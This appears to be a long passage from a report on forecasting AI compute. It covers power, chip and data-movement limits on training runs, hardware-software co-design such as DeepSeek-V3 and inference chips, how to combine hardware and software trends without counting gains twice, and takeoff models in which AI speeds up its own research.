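| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays in communication between chips | 3 × 10³¹ |

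Power was the tightest constraint, so Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the computation behind GPT-4, would probably be feasible. The range around each of these estimates spanned more than a factor of ten.

Chip supply looks less restrictive for one training run of that size than it did in 2024. The report equated 100 million H100-equivalents with 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take about 22 million. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, 22 million will be only 16% of the world's stock at the end of 2027. But it is 13 times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and developers need most of their chips for experiments and for serving customers.

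Forecasters disagree about whether power will limit growth. Patel doesn't expect it to be a lasting constraint in the United States, because developers can generate their own with turbines, ship engines, fuel cells or solar panels and batteries. Doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 from about $1.40 to $1.50 an hour, which AI companies can easily afford. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* warns that bottlenecks have made very fast growth less likely in the near term.

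The IEA's central projection for 2030 is 950 terawatt-hours for all data centres, an average of 108 gigawatts. The AI Futures Project's 300 gigawatts of AI capacity would exceed that even at half load, so at least one of the two forecasts is probably far off. Energy forecasts have been rising quickly. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reports that the research firm BNEF raised its estimate for American data centres in 2035 from 106 gigawatts to 194 in seven months. Patel's argument about cost suggests that power will delay particular sites more than it limits the world total.

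Data remains a possible limit. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues named data and energy as reasons AI progress might slow before 2030.

### When more chips don't allow a larger training run

Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph studied the fourth constraint in more detail in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024). They found that even with unlimited chips, the size of a training run would be limited, because the chips have to exchange results throughout training. In a three-month run, the chips begin to lose much of their efficiency above about 10²⁸ FLOP. Above about 10³¹ FLOP, the run becomes impossible even at very low efficiency.

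The efficiency loss comes from dividing the work into smaller pieces. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text and then adjusts its parameters, and the next step can't start until the adjustment is complete. A developer who wants to do more computation in the same three months has to split each step among more chips. Each chip then has less arithmetic to do, but the time spent exchanging results doesn't shrink as quickly. The exchanges also get slower as the group of chips grows. Patel puts the data transfer rate at tens of terabytes per second within a chip, about one terabyte per second between chips in the same rack, and a tenth of that between racks.

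The upper limit comes from the minimum time that any exchange between chips takes, even when it carries little data. In an invented but realistic example, a run of 10³¹ FLOP would, by a common rule of thumb, train a model with about 290 trillion parameters on 5,800 trillion tokens. With 4 million tokens in each batch, training takes 1.4 billion steps, and finishing in 90 days leaves 5.4 milliseconds for each step. If the model has 250 layers, each step must pass through all of them in order and then back again, which leaves about 11 microseconds per layer in each direction. Chips need roughly that long to exchange one set of results, so adding more chips would not help.

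With larger batches of 40 million tokens, the same run would need a tenth as many steps and have ten times as long for each. But beyond a certain size, the model learns little more per step from a larger batch, and researchers don't know exactly what that size will be for future models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also suggest models with fewer, wider layers, which need fewer exchanges in sequence. If developers can make either change without hurting performance, much larger runs become possible.

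The lower limit of 10²⁸ FLOP was about 100 times the largest training run when the paper appeared. At then-current growth rates, developers would reach it in about three years, in late 2027, well before the EUV ceiling matters. Newer racks that link 72 GPUs raise the limit. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on many separate tasks, is also less constrained by it, because groups of chips can generate the practice attempts independently. Developers can use any remaining chips for experiments or inference. A forecast of total computing power is therefore still useful for estimating how much AI the world can run, but it may overstate the size of the largest single model developers can train.

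## How chips and AI models are designed for each other

Developers can get around some of these limits on data movement without buying more chips. They can design a model for the hardware it will run on, and chip designers can build processors for the models they expect. Engineers call this hardware-software co-design. Some of it is unplanned, because researchers tend to keep the ideas that run well on the chips they already have.

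### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gave its name to the effect where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good or better.

Her main example is the deep neural network. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the methods they needed to train one. But the processors of the time worked through instructions in sequence and fetched data through a single channel to memory, which made large matrix multiplications very slow. Deep networks became widely used only after researchers started training them on graphics chips (GPUs) made for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

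Transformers, the design behind today's language models, also fit GPUs well. They consist mostly of matrix multiplications, and in training they process all the words of a text at once. The recurrent networks they replaced processed one word after another, which left much of a GPU idle. In *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*, Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025) argue that today's algorithms owe their success to this fit with today's hardware. Several of them work for a company that develops unconventional chips, so they have a commercial interest in this claim.

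The fact that a model design suits current chips doesn't prove that a better design lost. Hooker suggests capsule networks, an image-recognition design, as a recent example of one that did lose. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Nobody knows how good they would have become on suitable chips, and Hooker acknowledges that such questions are hard to answer.

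*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also direct the design of hardware, because software written for a new kind of chip creates a market for that chip. Nvidia's history supports this. According to *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026), the company added matrix circuits to its chips in 2017, then a unit for moving blocks of data in Hopper, and special memory for running totals in Blackwell. It also removed much of the graphics hardware from its data-centre chips. Neural networks may have needed luck to get started on GPUs, but once they made money, designers adapted chips to them. The hardware lottery probably does the most harm to ideas that are too new to have paying customers.

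### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually detailed account of deliberate co-design by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The company trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to comply with American export rules. The links between the GPUs in an H800 server carry 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100.

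| Hardware limit | DeepSeek's answer | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | Use only some of the parameters for each token | 250 billion operations per token in training, against 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Arithmetic speed and memory | Train with 8-bit numbers | Half the memory per parameter, with an accuracy loss below 0.25% |
| Memory size and bandwidth | Compress the key-value cache | 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for Llama 3.1 405B |
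| Slow links between servers | Limit how many servers each token visits | At most four servers instead of eight |
| Slower links within a server | Avoid splitting single multiplications across chips in training | No separate figure |
| One token per step | Predict an extra token and check it | 1.8 times as many tokens per second |

Chips do arithmetic faster on 8-bit numbers, but an 8-bit number has at most 256 possible values. When a group of numbers shares one scale, a scale that fits a very large value may round the small ones to zero. DeepSeek therefore gives each small group its own scale, with 128 values per group for the data passing through the model. The H800 chip's matrix circuits also drop digits when they add up products, so the software has to keep more precise running totals elsewhere on the chip. DeepSeek measured the accuracy loss on two smaller models before using the method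 on the full one.

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. In most layers, a router sends each token to 8 of 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and one more expert processes every token. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the experts sit on different chips, so the chips have to send each token to its experts and collect the results.

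In practice, an H800 can send about 160 gigabytes per second to other chips in its server but only about 40 to chips in another server. DeepSeek spreads the experts over eight servers and allows each token to use experts on at most four of them. The token crosses the slow link once per server, and the fast links distribute it from there. If the router chose eight experts at random, they would be on 5.3 servers on average, so the limit cuts the slow traffic by about a quarter or more. It cuts that traffic by half when the eight experts would otherwise be on eight different servers.

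**Attention with less memory traffic.** The key-value cache grows with every token. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3's compressed cache takes up 7 gigabytes, while Llama's would take up 52 of the 80 gigabytes on an H800. A smaller cache also speeds up the answer, because the chip has less to read at each step. FlashAttention, an example of co-design in *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025), reduces memory traffic without changing the model. It divides the attention calculation into blocks small enough to stay inside the processor, so the chip doesn't have to write large intermediate results to memory and read them back.

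DeepSeek also generates more tokens per step by having the model predict one extra token ahead. The next step checks that prediction, which is right 80–90% of the time. Checking adds little time when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, waiting for data from memory.

Only one choice in the table is a direct response to the change Nvidia made for export: avoiding splitting a single matrix multiplication across several chips during training. Such splitting requires the chips to exchange results in every layer, which was inefficient over the H800's slower links. The other choices would also help on an unrestricted H100, which has the same amount of memory and 8-bit arithmetic speed as the H800.

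The links were still a major constraint on DeepSeek. During training, up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing cores handled communication instead of arithmetic. For inference, Zhao and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum output speed if each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Sending tokens to the experts and back would take at least 0.24 milliseconds in each of 61 layers, which limits output to about 67 tokens per second for each user. On a rack of 72 GB200s, whose links are 18 times as fast as those between the H800 servers, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200 tokens per second.

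DeepSeek also divides the work of serving its models between groups of chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper about moving those models to Huawei's hardware, describes the original arrangement on H800s, in which groups of 32 GPUs process prompts and separate groups of 144 generate the answers. In the larger groups, each chip holds only a few experts and receives tokens for them from many users, which keeps its arithmetic units busier.

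DeepSeek dropped a promising 8-bit number format because Nvidia's Hopper chips have no circuits for it. The format gave better training accuracy than the standard ones in tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, but converting the numbers would have added 50–100% overhead to data exchange. Zhao and colleagues want future chips to convert such formats directly, add up 8-bit products more precisely and handle network traffic on a separate processor. They also want circuits that apply a separate scale to each group of numbers, which Nvidia has already built into its Blackwell chips.

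### Chips built for inference

Chip designers can go further and build a processor mainly for running finished models. OpenAI designed its first chip, Jalapeño, for inference and still depends on Nvidia and other suppliers for training, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs handle both. The available comparisons with Nvidia's GPUs differ in who ran the tests:

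| Chip | Result | Who measured |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium3 | Cheaper per token than every other tested chip except Vera Rubin, at all speeds per user | SemiAnalysis; Amazon's engineers helped check the tests |
| Google TPU | Cost per token similar to or lower than the GB300's | SemiAnalysis |
| Jalapeño | Over 700 tokens per second for a single user on DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI; SemiAnalysis watched the runs |

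Cost per token depends on pricing as well as engineering. In *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a podcast interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia, Patel said that Trainium rented for less than $10 billion a year per gigawatt, while GPUs cost $12–13 billion before the shortages of 2026. Trainium3 therefore doesn't have to outperform a GPU to be cheaper per token. Chen, Shan and Gao also found that Trainium3 reaches its full memory bandwidth even when it moves data in small pieces, a technical advantage over Nvidia's GPUs, which can't do this.

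In OpenAI's tests, its Jalapeño chip achieved up to 1.9 times as much work per watt as competing chips and 3.6 times lower latency, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Made A Chip And It Is Fast'* (2026). Jalapeño did this without predicting extra tokens, a technique its competitors used. However, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, point out that the tests used fixed-length prompts instead of realistic agent sessions. They also consider Blackwell the wrong comparison, because Jalapeño uses the same newer memory as Vera Rubin, which was already reaching customers while OpenAI had only engineering samples. By Nvidia's figures, Vera Rubin has 5.4 times the throughput per megawatt of the Blackwell-based GB200, so a chip could beat Blackwell by a wide margin and still trail Vera Rubin.

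Chips from Cerebras and Groq keep the model in SRAM, memory built into the processor itself, which is much faster than HBM but takes up far more silicon per gigabyte. Cerebras's WSE-3, a chip the size of a whole wafer, holds 44 gigabytes, and Groq's first chip holds 0.23 gigabytes. Storing DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits per parameter would take 9 H800s, 16 Cerebras wafers or more than 2,900 of those Groq chips, not counting the memory needed for caches.

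Patel thinks such chips are very good for customers who will pay for fast answers, but doubts that they can handle models with more than 10 trillion parameters and long contexts. This is his judgement, and SemiAnalysis doesn't list either company's chips among those it has tested on InferenceX. OpenAI does count Cerebras as a supplier.

### Do the gains multiply?

Patel makes a much larger claim for co-design in the Sequoia interview. Doubling the efficiency of the model, the low-level software and the chip separately should give an eightfold gain, but he says that optimising all three together can give a 100-fold gain. Interactions between the layers would have to contribute the remaining factor of 12.5.

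Patel doesn't provide a measurement of that extra factor. His closest figure is a roughly 30-fold improvement from Hopper to Blackwell on DeepSeek's models, which includes gains from faster memory, faster links and better software. He also says the layers' contributions are hard to separate, which makes the claim difficult to test.

DeepSeek-V3's efficiency gains can't be multiplied into one overall speedup. Compared with Llama 3.1 405B, it needs about 9.8 times less training arithmetic per token and 7.3 times less cache memory. Using 8-bit numbers can double a chip's peak arithmetic speed, and predicting an extra token raises output speed 1.8-fold. Multiplying these figures gives about 260, but no system became 260 times faster, because the figures measure different things and each improvement affects only part of the work.

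A rule called Amdahl's law sets a limit on such partial gains. If a fraction *x* of the running time can be accelerated, then:

**largest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − x)**

A chip that speeds up only 90% of the work in a task can make the whole task at most ten times faster, even if the chip is infinitely fast. Making the task 100 times faster requires speeding up at least 99% of the work.

Ding and Shang (2026), in *Learning to Formulate*, tested the interaction more directly. They simulated a small GPU running a language model with half a billion parameters, and optimised its software, its hardware and then both together without exceeding a fixed chip area. Their results imply the following speed-ups over the original design:

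| | Software only | Chip only | Product of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a prompt | 1.32 | 2.27 | 3.00 | 2.65 |
| Writing tokens | 1.07 | 2.20 | 2.36 | 2.34 |

Designing the chip and software together gave a slightly smaller speedup than the product of the speedups from optimising each alone. Ding and Shang emphasise that joint design was about 2.2 times as fast at writing tokens as optimising the software alone, but only 6% faster than optimising the chip alone.

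Another of their simulations shows how the gain from changing hardware and software together can exceed the product of the separate gains. A program can process a matrix in larger blocks, which reduces memory traffic but needs more registers, the small, fast storage next to the arithmetic units. On the original chip, larger blocks were slower, so an engineer who tested only the software change would have rejected it. But larger blocks became part of the fastest design once the chip had more registers and a different cache.

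In principle, this effect can be very large. Ding and Shang describe a hypothetical program that runs ten times faster if two resources are both increased, but no faster if only one is. Patel's 100-fold gain is therefore possible, but the only experiment here that separates the layers found nothing close to it. However, a small simulated chip may miss interactions that appear across thousands of real chips.

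The measured gains from specialisation in past projects were very large. Yazdanbakhsh, who works at Google DeepMind, reports that Google's first TPU performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt on neural networks as the alternatives. Anton, a machine built for scientific simulation, was 500 times as fast as ordinary hardware. But both replaced general-purpose machines. Designers can make that change only once, and today's GPUs already have much of the specialised hardware.

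In *AI+HW 2035*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) set a target of making AI training and inference 1,000 times more efficient within ten years, which would require efficiency to double every year. The group includes researchers from universities and many chip companies and wants governments to fund the work, so the target is best read as an ambition rather than a forecast.

How ambitious the target is depends on how efficiency is defined. Five chip generations, one every two years, would give only a 19-fold gain if each matched the H100's 1.8-fold improvement in arithmetic per watt. But Chen, Cong and colleagues want to measure "intelligence per joule", which also counts gains from better models. Patel estimates that the energy needed to reach a fixed benchmark score has been falling about 40-fold a year. At that rate, the industry would meet the target in less than two years.

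### The costs of specialising

Hooker wrote in 2020 that a new chip typically took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and was worth building only if its intended use lasted more than three years. But AI models change within months, and according to Patel, people at AI companies don't know what model architecture they will be using a year from now. Chip designers therefore have to design for operations that future models will probably still use, such as matrix multiplication, or risk building a chip for a model that nobody uses any more.

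Software adds to the risk. Each chip needs its own kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operations such as attention. Developers have long had a reason to stay with Nvidia's GPUs because so many kernels already exist for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Yazdanbakhsh gives the example of EPIC, a 1990s processor design that relied on software tools to find instructions that could run in parallel. It failed commercially because the tools weren't good enough and the design was incompatible with customers' existing software.

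Patel argues that the strongest lock-in now comes from the models. DeepSeek chose the dimensions of V3's experts to suit Hopper, and he says the model runs poorly on TPUs. A matrix unit built for blocks 256 numbers wide is half idle if a model supplies blocks 128 wide. Rewriting the kernels can't fully fix this, because the dimensions are part of the trained model. Companies that build on Chinese open models therefore have a reason to buy Nvidia GPUs even if they write no CUDA code.

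Nvidia and Google also network their chips differently. Nvidia connects 72 GPUs through switches, so any chip can reach any other quickly. Google links about 8,000 TPUs at high speed, but messages often have to pass through other chips. Patel says OpenAI's models use a smaller share of their parameters for each token than Anthropic's do, and that this inclines the two companies towards different hardware. A design can become very efficient on one kind of chip but expensive to move to another when a better kind of model appears elsewhere.

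Large companies hedge against the hardware lottery by using several kinds of chip. According to Patel, Google has three TPU design programmes with different architectures and also rents GPUs from xAI for $11 an hour each. Anthropic trains mostly on TPUs and runs its models largely on Trainium and GPUs. A small research group usually can't afford to optimise for several kinds of hardware, so the lottery affects it more.

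### AI-written code and AI-assisted chip design

AI models are reducing the work needed to move software between chips. In one of Ding and Shang's experiments, an AI agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra started with unoptimised code for an attention calculation. After about ten minutes of writing time, plus tests on the chip and some help diagnosing problems, it produced a program that ran 6 to 50 times as fast. The program was about as fast as FlashInfer, an established library of attention kernels, at three of the four context lengths tested, and slower at the shortest.

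The gains over good existing code were smaller. The agent's versions of complete layers of Qwen3-8B, an open model, ran 7.5% faster on average than SGLang, a widely used inference program. On a mixture-of-experts model, the average gain was 2%, and one case ran 10% slower. Faster layers also didn't always make the service faster, since the delay before the first token fell by about 5% for long prompts but rose by 6% for a short one.

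Even so, matching specialists' code quickly could matter a great deal for a chip with few kernels. Chen, Shan and Gao say that software used to be a huge obstacle for Trainium but no longer is. AI-written code may be only part of the reason, because Anthropic reportedly helped write Trainium's software libraries. Ding and Shang tested their agent on an Nvidia chip, for which it had plenty of good code to draw on. An unfamiliar processor would be a harder test. Better kernels also can't add circuits that a chip lacks, so an idea like the capsule network would still be at a disadvantage.

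Chip design is getting faster as well. OpenAI said in June 2026 that its own models helped it take Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months because they start from when the team was hired. Roach (2026) reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that OpenAI halved the typical development time.

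It is unclear how much of this came from AI, and nobody has compared the project with a similar one that didn't use it. In November, OpenAI reported that its models had optimised circuits used in the finished chip, and that it was applying the same approach with AMD. Shan and colleagues believe AI sped up the work, but they also credit a strong team, high spending and pragmatic design choices.

A faster design process shortens only part of the wait for a new chip. According to Shan and colleagues, work on Jalapeño began in mid-2024, and OpenAI expected to have a limited number of systems running by the end of 2026, about two and a half years later. Larger numbers are due in 2027. A second generation could take less time, since OpenAI already has a team and was well into the design by August.

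## Modelling hardware progress, software progress and their feedback

The forecasting identity multiplies a hardware trend by a software trend. The result is wrong if the same gain appears in both trends, or if a software improvement helps more on some chips than on others. It can also be wrong if faster progress in one trend speeds up the other.

### Counting the same gain twice

Suppose a developer spends $30 million on a training run that uses 8-bit numbers. A year later, a new chip sells for the same price and has the same 8-bit speed, but its new circuits handle 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones. Researchers learn to train in 4 bits without making the model worse, and they also find an algorithm that needs a third fewer operations. The same model now costs $10 million to train, so the true gain is threefold.

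A forecaster could measure the hardware trend by the highest speed on the specification sheet or by the speed at a fixed precision. The software trend could use the cost of reaching a given score or the number of operations it takes. The four possible combinations give three different answers:

| Hardware measure | Software measure | Hardware gain | Software gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
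| Highest listed speed | Cost | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Highest listed speed | Operations | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 8-bit speed | Cost | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 8-bit speed | Operations | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A forecast counts the move to 4 bits twice if it combines the highest listed speed with cost, and misses the move if it combines 8-bit speed with a count of operations. Each halving of precision can double the error, so counting the move from 16 bits to 4 twice could make a forecast four times too high.

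The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows how easily this can happen. According to the log in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), an 8-bit output layer and two other changes cut the record from 204 seconds to 188.5. The 8-bit layer depends on circuits whose speed may already be counted in the hardware trend, but because the contest fixes the hardware, the whole improvement looks like software progress.

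Price data raise the same problem. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, cites an estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year, based on dividing the fall in the price of open models by the fall in the price of hardware. If the hardware prices are for a fixed precision, the software estimate includes the savings from lower precision. This causes no error as long as the forecaster uses the same hardware prices for the hardware half of the identity.

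### The interaction term

Consistent measures prevent double counting, but they don't settle whether the 4-bit gain belongs to hardware or software. The new method is useless on the old chip, and the new circuits are useless with the old method. A model can represent this with a third term:

**log(gain) = a × chip + b × method + c × chip × method**

"Chip" is 0 for the old chip and 1 for the new one, and "method" works the same way. For the move to 4 bits, *a* and *b* are zero and *c* is log 2, because the gain appears only when both change. If *c* is zero, multiplying the separate gains gives the combined gain. The gains reinforce each other if *c* is positive and overlap if it is negative. In Ding and Shang's simulation of a chip reading a prompt, *c* was slightly negative (the logarithm of 0.88). For Dylan Patel's claim of a 100-fold gain from co-design to hold, *c* would have to be large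 and positive.

To estimate *c*, an analyst needs to measure both the old and the new software on both the old and the new chip, at the same output quality. InferenceX's repeated tests could supply much of this data for inference. For training, a developer would have to rerun old methods on new clusters, which is expensive and brings no commercial benefit. Historical trends are a poor substitute because chips and software have improved together every year, so a regression on past data can't easily separate software gains from gains that needed better chips.

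### Software gains that grow with scale

The number of chips can matter as well as their type. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations produced that gain.

Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations, experiments that change one component of a model at a time and measure how much more computation the model needs to reach the same loss (its average error in predicting text). Most of the changes they tested, such as better activation functions and optimisers, improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, all the tested changes since the LSTM, a recurrent network common before the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7,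 so the changes helped less in combination than their separate gains implied. Even after including published estimates for data, tokenisers and mixture-of-experts models, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one, and they extrapolate that it was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. By contrast, improvements to the transformer after 2017 were worth about the same at every size they tested. The move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, which corrected the balance between model size and training data, also produced a gain that depends on scale.

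Extrapolated to the large training runs of 2023, at about 10²² FLOP, the gains look like this:

| Innovation | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain Moore's law would give over a decade.

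An equation for such an innovation needs an interaction with compute:

**software multiplier = m × (C ÷ C₀)^γ**

*C* is the physical compute of the training run, *m* is the multiplier at a reference amount *C₀*, and *γ* measures how quickly the advantage grows with compute. If *γ* is zero, the multiplier is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a modern transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year when training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. That implies a *γ* of about 0.35, so the advantage is about 2.2 times as large in a run with ten times the compute.

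If software progress depends on compute growth, a slowdown in chip supply slows software progress too. Suppose compute growth falls from 4.1-fold to twofold a year. A forecaster who treats software progress as an independent trend of 63% a year would expect effective compute to grow 3.3-fold a year. With a *γ* of 0.35, the software multiplier would grow by only 27% a year and effective compute would grow 2.5-fold. After five years, the forecast that treats software as independent would be about 3.5 times too high.

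The result also depends on the model used as the baseline. The same series of mixture-of-experts models increases its advantage over an LSTM by 63% a year, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold. A forecaster estimating how much better next year's methods will be should therefore compare them with this year's methods, not with those of 2012.

The main weakness of this work is that it extrapolates from small models. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so a small error in the LSTM's scaling curve becomes a large one at 10²² FLOP. Researchers have also put far less effort into scaling LSTMs than transformers, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

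Better training data may explain some of the difference. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, they attribute a 12-fold efficiency gain to better data and a 3.7-fold gain to better models. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 1.9-fold a year. That is well below the threefold rate in many forecasts, as one would expect of small models if larger runs gain more.

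Even between two current models, the measured difference in software efficiency can vary with the type of text. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic says that its training method needs 45 times less compute than DeepSeek V4 Pro's to reach the same loss on research papers, 48 times less on computer code and 127 times less on mathematical reasoning.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

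In November 2026, OpenAI published some of the data that a better estimate would need. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning and other refinements. OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data.

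The evaluation group METR fitted a trend to these figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Ordinary scaling laws instead predict that the yearly improvement shrinks if effective compute grows at a steady rate, because each year removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss.

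The faster fall therefore suggests that effective compute for pretraining grew faster, but it doesn't show why. Doubling the number of chips can reduce loss as much as halving the operations an algorithm needs, and the trend tracks loss by release date instead of training compute. To separate the two effects, analysts would need to know the number of operations in each training run and the precision of the arithmetic. To test how the effects interact, they would also need to run the new methods with the old amount of compute.

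One plausible explanation for the steep part of the curve comes from a LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), who argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it succeeded in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of new chips at almost the same time. If so, the steep part mostly reflects one company catching up, and forecasters shouldn't extrapolate it far.

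The measurements have problems too. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test sample is small and that the figures may not correct for the new tokeniser OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. A tokeniser is the program that splits text into tokens. If the new one put more text into each token, each token would be harder to predict, and earlier progress would look slower than it was. That could exaggerate the change in trend, but the switch came too early to cause a sudden break in 2026.

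Pretraining loss also doesn't capture a large part of software progress. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's loss curve. Conversely, the 2026 break in OpenAI's loss doesn't appear in two broad indexes of AI capability, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the gap, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

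### Davidson's takeoff model

None of these equations includes AI systems that do research themselves. Tom Davidson, at Open Philanthropy, included them in an economic model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

The model builds on Cotra's biological anchors but makes hardware and software progress depend on research. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it has one production function for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each takes capital (*K*), labour (*L*), effective compute (*C*), the level of automation and general productivity (*A*). In simplified form, the research functions look like this:

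**research = A × (w₁K^ρ + w₂L^ρ + w₃C^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

The weights *w* set the importance of each input, and *ρ* sets how easily one can replace another. If *ρ* is 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes. As *ρ* becomes very negative, the scarcest input determines the result, as memory did in the model of chip production. Automation lets compute do more of the tasks that used to need people.

Research then improves efficiency, with a separate equation of the same form for hardware and for software:

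**efficiency = (cumulative research)^r**

If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative research makes chips or algorithms four times as efficient. Better chips and algorithms both increase effective compute, which is an input to the research functions in the next period. Hardware and software progress therefore speed each other up, which the simple identity can't represent.

The value of *r* determines whether software progress can accelerate by itself. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and the amount of research it does is proportional to software efficiency. If *r* is above 1, each improvement produces enough extra research to make the next one come sooner. If *r* is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI researchers improve, and progress slows.

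Davidson's median forecast was that AGI, meaning AI that can do all cognitive work, would arrive in 2045, and that going from 20% to full automation would take 3.6 years. Forecasts from late 2026 put AGI much earlier. Davidson's model has no separate terms for wafers, packaging or memory, so it can't represent a shortage of one component.

### Three feedback loops with different delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and the factories that make them.

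The software loop has the shortest delay and chip production the longest. Figures from earlier in the report give a rough idea of the difference:

| Loop | Time for one pass | Complete passes in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, for a large training run | 12 |
| Chip technology | About 2.5 years, from OpenAI's schedule for Jalapeño | 1 |
| Chip production | 2–5 years, for a new chip factory | 0 or 1 |

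AI could shorten all of these times, and some software improvements don't need a new training run. But forecasters can largely ignore the two hardware loops when forecasting the next three years, though not when forecasting 2035. The hardware loops could also keep progress going after the easy software improvements run out.

The AI Futures Project's timelines model, which the group updates every few months, includes only the software feedback loop. The model takes a forecast of compute for training and experiments as an input, and growth in that forecast slows in later years. Software progress depends on labour, the compute available for experiments and the researchers' skill in choosing experiments. In the model, AI can therefore speed up software research but not the building of chip factories.

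This is a reasonable simplification for forecasts of 2027 or 2028, since AI-built factories would open too late to affect them. It probably underestimates computing power in later years if AI has automated chip design and construction by then. Thomas Kwa of METR has reduced the model to eight parameters. According to METR's *Notes*, his version predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

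### Would too few chips for experiments stop the acceleration?

According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the software loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and might compress as many as ten. The main objection is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a company could run a million automated researchers and still have to wait for the results.

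How much this matters depends on *ρ*. The following example uses the research equation with only two inputs, labour and experiment compute, and gives them equal weight. The number of chips stays the same while AI multiplies the labour:

| Increase in labour | Speed-up if ρ = 0 | If ρ = −0.2 | If ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000-fold | 32 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 2 |

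The results are fairly close for a tenfold increase but very far apart for a thousandfold one, so it is hard to tell from early evidence whether the acceleration would continue.

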